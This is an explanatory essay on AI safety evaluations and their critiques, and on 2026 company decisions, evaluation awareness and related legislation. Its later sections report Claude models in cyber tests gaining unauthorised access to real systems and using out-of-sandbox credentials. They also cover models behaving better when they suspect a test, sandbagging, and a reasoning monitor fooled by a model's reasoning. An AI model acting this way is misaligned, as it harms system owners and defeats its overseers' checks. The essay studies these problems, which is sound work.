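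One participant in the 2024 discussion of NIST raised a more basic doubt, arguing that units are useful to engineers mostly because they reflect laws of nature, and that nobody has found such laws for AI. Until somebody does, the participant argued, attempts to define units of risk will be vague descriptions that look like science. The participant's example was biosafety levels, the graded precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, which AI companies had begun to imitate. Accidents have been frequent in laboratories trying to follow these precautions.

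Someone who had written extensively about biosecurity replied that this blamed the wrong thing. The levels work well for setting the precautions a laboratory should take. The separate system that sorts microbes into risk groups is seriously flawed because it relies on lists of known pathogens rather than the actual risk. Regulation, oversight and transparency are also patchy. Anyone designing a safety framework for AI faces both problems, because good precautions won't help much if the tests assign a model to the wrong level or if nobody checks that the company follows the rules.

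METR's time horizon is the kind of unit the sceptic had in mind, since no known law connects the length of a task to the danger of a model. It was still informative for several generations of models. METR then could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the failure one would expect from a measure based on a pattern in past results without an understanding of why the pattern holds.

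### The case against evaluations

Critics of evaluations have several different complaints, and some of them contradict each other.

The ControlAI adviser argued that companies should have to prove that their research won't cause human extinction, because leading experts have warned that AI could. Evaluators instead let a company continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, although AISI says it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

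A critic of the article replied that evaluators didn't put the burden there. Where no law forbids something, the public has to persuade lawmakers to pass one. American drug regulation got stricter in stages, and the government did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, when it built on earlier laws after a disaster had caused a public outcry. The comparison is fair, but it can also be used against the critic, because the outcry followed a disaster and the adviser wants to act before one happens.

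Outside evaluators depend on companies, which control whether and when they get access to a model, and what they may say afterwards. According to the adviser, insiders had said in private that they couldn't criticise companies publicly without losing access. Several leading people at METR and AISI used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Barnes has said that METR has not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. She also said that METR hires from the same pool of people as the companies because it has to assess their arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models. Others pointed out that financial regulators hire from the banks for the same reason.

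These replies deal with money and expertise better than with access. METR concedes that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude in its early tests, which it did under nondisclosure agreements, without the access it needed, and without any formal expectation that the results would affect deployment. METR had much better access at Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic still decided whether to grant it. One reader added that even honest evaluators may miss the same things as company staff if they share friends and assumptions with them, and that it would be good to have a competent group from entirely outside that circle.

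Evan Hubinger, whose work at Anthropic includes testing whether safety training removes deception, made the most careful version of the argument about false reassurance in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He distinguishes tests of capability from tests of alignment. To test for a capability, testers can train a model on the task they are worried about. If the model has the ability, the training should bring it out, unless the model can interfere with its own training. Researchers call this gradient hacking, and it would take a very advanced model.

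Testers have no similar method for alignment. A deceptive model can pass by behaving well, and detecting the deception may be harder than training an aligned model. Hubinger therefore thinks that evaluating alignment will probably require understanding what happens inside the model. A company that relied only on outside auditors' behavioural tests could miss deception completely. His argument also gives a practical reason to keep capability and alignment evaluations separate, whatever people call them.

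Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that Hubinger is too optimistic about capability evaluations, because training can fail without gradient hacking or any deception by the model. Testers usually train a model to imitate human demonstrations, but the model may do a task best in a way humans don't, so imitation would make it look less capable than it is. The training may also need more examples than the testers have.

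Users may also later build software that gets more out of a released model than the testers did. A defender of safety frameworks suggested that companies could plan for this, for example by testing how well a model corrects its own mistakes. If the model scored above a certain level, they would release it only to partners whose software they could evaluate directly.

Dangerous-capability evaluations can help companies build stronger models, because every new test gives developers another score to raise. One critic argued that evaluators create unwarranted confidence if they don't try hard to bring out a model's abilities, but publish methods that make models more capable if they do.

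The second half of the dilemma seems weaker than the first. A reader replied that OpenAI's work on improving its trained models was far larger than METR's elicitation efforts, and that simple methods already bring out most of a model's ability. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on the programming test SWE-bench with hardly any supporting software, compared with 74% at its best. Others argued that measuring an ability is different from improving it, and that without measurement people would not know what models can do. Some tests, such as one that scores how well a model resists disinformation, may even reward progress in defence.

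**Using money badly.** The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that evaluations can be useful but worries that much of the work follows the reasoning "Something must be done. This is something." He judges a proposed evaluation by four criteria, and often sees proposals that fail all of them:

- Researchers can measure the result rigorously, with few arbitrary choices that would let them get the answer they want.
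- It gives information over a wide range of ability, so that it is useful for longer than the brief period when models are crossing one threshold.
- It concerns an ability that clearly worries people.
- It leads to a useful response.

METR's focus on automated AI research is harder to justify under the third criterion. Ngo gives hacking and deception as abilities that worry many people, but says automated AI research worries only those who already believe AI threatens human survival. METR concentrates on automated AI research because it makes other dangers harder to rule out, which is a good reason for a researcher but may not persuade a minister. The time horizon meets the second criterion much better than METR's original replication test, which was built around a single threshold.

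Ngo expects new models, demonstrations and early accidents to prompt more action than evaluations do. He advises evaluators to aim either at insight or at persuasion, because he thinks trying for both is likely to achieve neither. This challenges the governance view and much existing practice. Barnes's 2022 project, for example, appealed to its supporters partly because it promised to be both informative and vivid.

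A blunter critic suspected that funders like evaluations because they produce something concrete. A theoretical project may come to nothing, and a policy campaign may change no policy, but a finished test gives the funder something to show for its money. Companies also welcome evaluations, so the funder sees its work used and stays on good terms with everyone. The critic offered this as speculation, and it would explain why evaluations are popular without showing that any particular one was a poor use of money.

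### Three tests under each definition

How a test is classified depends heavily on the definition used, as three examples show. In the first test, a model answers questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses. In the second, a model tries to set up a copy of itself on a new server without human help. In the third, a model is given a reason to mislead its user, and the test records whether it does. The first five rows of the table show whether each test counts as alignment research, and the last two show whether it counts as the kind of work named in the row.

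| Definition | Bioweapons knowledge | Autonomy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving models the right aims | No | No | Only as a check on a method for changing the behaviour |
| Making it possible to do ambitious things safely | Probably not, since the danger is misuse by people | Perhaps, if it helps predict and control later models | Yes |
| Designing, training, inspecting and testing AI to get the intended outcomes | Yes, if developers use it to train the model to refuse | Yes, if it guides the design and not just restrictions | Yes |
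| All technical AI safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever a researcher does in order to align AI | Depends on the tester | Depends on the tester | Depends on the tester |
| Support for governance | Yes, many safety frameworks have a threshold for it | Yes, where a rule refers to it | Yes, but it is hard to base a rule on |
| Science of measurement | Designing the test counts, but running it is routine | Yes, because long tasks are hard to score and compare | Yes, because the model may recognise the test |

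The cells are judgements, and defenders of each view might change a few. The bioweapons test is the furthest from alignment in the ordinary sense, because the model may be doing just what its user asks. The deception test is the closest, but a small change in its design would make it a test of capability. If the testers told the model to deceive someone and scored how convincing it was, the narrow definition would exclude the test as clearly as it excludes the other two.

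Some deception evaluations test whether AI systems are able to deceive. In comments to NIST, Apollo Research said that it was focusing on the capability of AI systems to deceive their users or designers, and on prerequisites such as situational awareness. The category name "deception evals" therefore doesn't show whether the tests in it measure capability.

Capability tests can also support judgements about alignment. Redwood Research points out that measuring how well a model could evade detection would, in theory, help people decide how much to trust an assessment that found it well behaved.

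### Words, people and money

A dispute is about words rather than substance if it disappears once each side is allowed its preferred term. Shlegeris and habryka's disagreement about METR disappeared this way, but the question of whether NIST could handle unsettled research remained. Much of the argument about whether evaluations "are" alignment research is also about words. Someone can define alignment research narrowly enough to exclude evaluations and still think evaluations are more valuable. One LessWrong commenter wanted a separate name for the whole field, including governance, evaluations and lobbying, so that "AI alignment" could mean something narrower. The same commenter was grateful to people working on policy and on evaluations that support it, and frustrated with alignment.

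The critics' main claims do not depend on how evaluations are classified. They concern whether evaluations speed up AI development, make regulation more likely, give false comfort or take talent from alignment research. The effect on talent depends on what evaluators would otherwise do, and Barnes describes METR as hiring people who might instead work at leading AI companies. Hiring such a person takes talent from alignment research if they would have joined a company's alignment team, but not if they would have worked on improving its products.

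The critics also disagree about how to spend the money. Only the ControlAI adviser argues against evaluations themselves, and would invest no more in them, preferring that people inform the public and lawmakers about extinction risk. A sympathetic reader thought the money that went to METR and Apollo would have been better spent at Palisade, which also tests models but whose report on resistance to shutdown ControlAI finds more useful in its campaigns. Ngo wants funders to keep supporting talented people who work on evaluations, but wants those people to choose and design their tests differently.

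Labels still affect where money goes. Anyone funding "alignment" or running a workshop for "alignment researchers" has to decide whether METR's staff are eligible. In one argument over funding, a critic objected to spending 4% of the world's "alignment" budget on AI Village, a public project that tests AI agents, and was asked whether METR should get less too. The question only arises if both count as alignment. Under the narrow definition, neither would be in that budget, and the critic would have to compare them with other safety or governance work.

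How evaluators are classified also affects statistics. *Defining alignment research* warns that popular comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading, partly because so many people in machine learning just build products. It is similarly unclear whether evaluators belong in the alignment count. In McAleese's count, moving the 100 staff listed under evaluations out of the technical total would shrink it by about a sixth.

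## Whether evaluations have informed decisions and research

The case for evaluations depends more on whether they are useful than on what kind of research they are. According to the yearly reviews, capability evaluations show developers and regulators which precautions they need. Some researchers hope that evaluations also produce knowledge useful for alignment. By late 2026 there were enough documented cases to check both claims, although most of the detailed ones come from one company, Anthropic.

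### Safeguards and delays

At least four times in 2025 and 2026, a company strengthened its precautions or delayed wider access to a model, citing the model's known or suspected dangerous abilities as one reason.

| When | What the company thought the model could do | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might help substantially with biological weapons | Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards than Claude Sonnet 4 |
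| February to June 2026 | The first Claude Mythos models were unusually good at cyberattacks | Anthropic offered them only to selected partners until it had better safeguards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic kept strict biology safeguards on the version for general use |

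Anthropic's release of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is fairly clear evidence that a judgement about capability can change which precautions a developer takes. Anthropic released the two models together but applied different precautions to them because it thought only Opus 4 might have crossed the capability threshold.

The Mythos delay was the largest sacrifice, at least by Anthropic's account. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Amodei also says that worrying results in biology trials led Anthropic to adopt filters so strict that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He was answering a critic and had a strong incentive to emphasize his company's sacrifices. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot, but thinks that other considerations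 forced its decisions in several cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how an evaluation result can affect who gets access to a model. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos directly. Because the model was better at cyberattacks than earlier ones, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. But it let every Fable user search source code for vulnerabilities.

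As of version 5.2 in November, an older model still answers when Fable blocks a request about biology or cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that the same level of protection now disrupts users less.

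In the four cases, the results influenced who got access to the models, when, and with what safeguards, roughly as the reviews' theory of change predicts. No company abandoned a model. But a correct test result doesn't help much if the precaution it triggers fails. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and then lowered its retrospective assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

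### How well companies explain their results

Companies also use evaluations to argue that a model does not need more precautions. According to a 2025 critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the published results mostly did not support such claims, because the companies rarely explained why a given score meant a model was safe.

Biology has some of the clearest examples of companies reporting test results without fully explaining how to interpret them. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say what score would show that they could. Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores for comparison.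 Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which ones its decision depended on.

The cybersecurity reports had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not solve professional-level hacking challenges often enough to be dangerous, yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. That may have been too low, since a practice challenge is easier than attacking a defended company, but readers could not tell what rate OpenAI would consider dangerous.

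The critique also argued that companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation:

- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
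- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.

The critic admitted that these examples were cherry-picked, since companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples don't show that any of the models was dangerous, and the critic thought Meta's was not. But a company that can miss this much of a model's ability can't safely assume that a low score is reassuring. Outsiders can repeat some tests on public models, but only after the release decision that the tests were supposed to inform.

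None of the companies seems to have replied publicly to the critique. Anthropic has since conceded some of the general problem, writing in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company recommended that developers report statistical uncertainty and document their test setups. Its advice was mainly about how models respond to users, including people in crisis, so it only partly addresses the complaint about dangerous capabilities.

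Anthropic's reports have become more informative, but they do not fully answer the main objection. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission in any such exercise had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

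Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. He also wanted to know what result would have changed the company's mind. The 2025 critique had asked for the same missing information.

METR, which had access to private material, has also found Anthropic's reasoning incomplete. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This finding is similar to the 2025 critic's complaint, though it leaves open whether the risk was in fact low.

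### Evaluation awareness and tests that became too easy

Gavin Leech was also pessimistic about evaluations in his editorial for the 2025 shallow review, which has a section on "the looming end of evals". He listed cheating, sandbagging, poor elicitation and deception among the pressures on evaluations, and wrote that nobody really knew how large their effect was. Companies were leaving less time for tests before release, sometimes only a week.

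One of his examples was evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was in a test 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic tried to measure whether this affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by altering its internal activity to suppress the awareness. The rate of misaligned behaviour in artificial scenarios designed to elicit it rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, so at least some of the model's good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

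Evaluation awareness was still a problem a year later. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment's results. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how they would behave in real use.

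The system card for Mythos 5.2 also includes a measure based on the model's internal activity, which the LessWrong user cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to treat the situation as a test and this seems to affect some of its behaviour.

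| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic measured different things in different ways, so these figures do not mean that awareness has fallen since Sonnet 4.5's 58%. Mythos 5.2 clearly has the highest rate of the four models in the table. As cheema points out, the table does not show how the awareness changed behaviour. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test makes the results too optimistic, while one that plays along with an obviously artificial story could make them too pessimistic. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either effect for Mythos 5.2.

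Leech's other example was a test that had become too easy. Anthropic used to rely on automated tasks to rule out dangerous levels of AI research ability, but Opus 4.5 roughly reached the thresholds Anthropic had set. The tasks were like the short jobs a junior researcher does in a day, so passing them did not show that the model could do the whole job. Anthropic still judged that the model could not, based partly on a survey of employees who used Claude heavily for programming.

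Such a survey has weaknesses because the employees work for the company that wants to release the model, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Leech cites a METR study in which even skilled programmers estimated this very poorly. But regular users may notice failures in long projects that a short test would miss, so their opinions are useful as one piece of evidence.

By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were no longer informative. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. In November it relied more on an index that combines many capability scores, and on how fast the index was rising. This gave it a number to compare with a threshold that would be met if its models doubled the company's rate of AI progress.

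Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When it recalculated the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Anthropic said it did not believe that using the model internally had doubled its rate of progress. Mowshowitz objected that nobody could be confident of this with so much of the range above 2. One possible defence of Anthropic's view is that some of the acceleration may have come from causes besides AI, which would make the models' contribution smaller than 1.88.

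The day after Mythos 5.2's release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all. Anthropic's policy covers both observed and expected acceleration, and the company based this decision on the models it expected to build rather than on the test, which had been inconclusive.

METR had raised the same issue a few days earlier in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

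Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

### How limited capabilities support a safety argument

Evaluators who distrust a company's evidence about alignment may still accept that its models are safe because the models are not capable enough to do great harm. METR did roughly this in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and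 thought Anthropic's report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report then argues that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably limit the damage. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation from outside Anthropic, notes that the company set out this part of the report more formally than the parts on automated research and weapons.

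A simplified version of the argument shows why capability evidence matters so much. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it must be able to do so, it must try, and the safeguards must fail. The probability of all three is

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

Suppose tests leave only a 2% chance that a model can cause a particular catastrophe. The total risk is then at most 2%, even if the model would certainly try and the safeguards would certainly fail. If the model certainly can cause the catastrophe, capability no longer limits the risk, and the safety argument depends entirely on alignment and safeguards.

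Evidence about capabilities helps alignment researchers mainly by giving them more time. It lets a company use a model whose aims nobody can verify, but only while the model remains weak in the relevant ways. The case for using such a model also depends on an upper limit on its abilities, which tests are bad at establishing. The limitations Anthropic lists in its report include sudden changes as models grow and the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

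A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had used similar reasoning, giving Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities as one reason the risk of sabotage was low. Models had improved greatly by the October 2026 review, so this argument had less margin. Mythos 5.2 then showed stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, which weakened several of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic said its conclusion had more support than it needed and still held. Mowshowitz agreed, but worried that judging each model by how it differs from the last could keep an old argument in use for too long.

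The October review is only moderate evidence that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### What capability tests revealed about alignment

The best example of capability tests producing knowledge about alignment comes from cybersecurity evaluations that went wrong. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during these evaluations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network and were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

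In its first account, in July, Anthropic said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It told Congress much the same in a letter that it later partly retracted. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew its first diagnosis, which it now thought had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

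The assessment identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

To separate real belief from rationalisation, the researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When it saw clearer signs that it was not in a simulation, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system.

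The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that it did not have permission. An internal research model stopped as soon as it understood that the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns.

The incidents complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness because the models were connected to the real world, and believing or pretending they were in a test made harmful behaviour easier to justify.

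The tests scored whether a model found the hidden information, so the scores alone would not have shown how it treated other people's systems. The researchers learned about alignment from the transcripts and follow-up experiments, and only because a mistake had given the models a real opportunity to cause harm. The case supports the claim that capability tests can inform alignment research, but it does not justify running them carelessly.

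When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to training, biased reasoning fell on a test that the models had not trained on. Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The researchers never found a single root cause, and they had seen milder forms of both problems before, so they mainly learned from the incidents how serious known faults could become.

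The findings also showed a weakness in existing propensity tests. Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added such a test. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

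Later models did better still on a related test with more than 1,800 scenarios. These took place in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model is not supposed to leave. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This looks like progress, but Mythos 5.2 is also the model that most often suspects that it is being tested, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

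The incidents showed that testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous, and they changed decisions as well as research. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. It also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

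### Evaluations in legislation

Evaluations have changed fewer decisions by regulators than by companies, at least in the United States, where the main federal rules on evaluations are still proposals. Evidence about capabilities has still influenced the debate. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in American AI policy after Anthropic announced Mythos and its cyber capabilities in April 2026. Officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them more seriously. It is hard to say how much of this came from test results and how much from Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from the public.

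A draft called the Great American AI Act followed in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, with a director in charge of evaluating AI systems from the United States and its competitors. It would also override several state laws on AI developers. In July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the part on advanced AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's full name includes "Independent Evaluation". The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

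By early December there were three main federal proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All of them would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would use the evaluations differently:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a test could directly hold up a release.
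- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of these is law. An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The state laws already in force rely more on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that companies should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a law can make a company follow its own testing policy, but the company still chooses most of the thresholds.

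The EU's AI Act legally requires some developers to evaluate their models, but it does not set a score at which a company must delay or withdraw a model. The safeguards and delays at Anthropic and OpenAI resulted mainly from the companies' own policies and judgement. There is therefore much better evidence that evaluations inform developers' decisions than that they have so far enabled regulators to overrule a developer.
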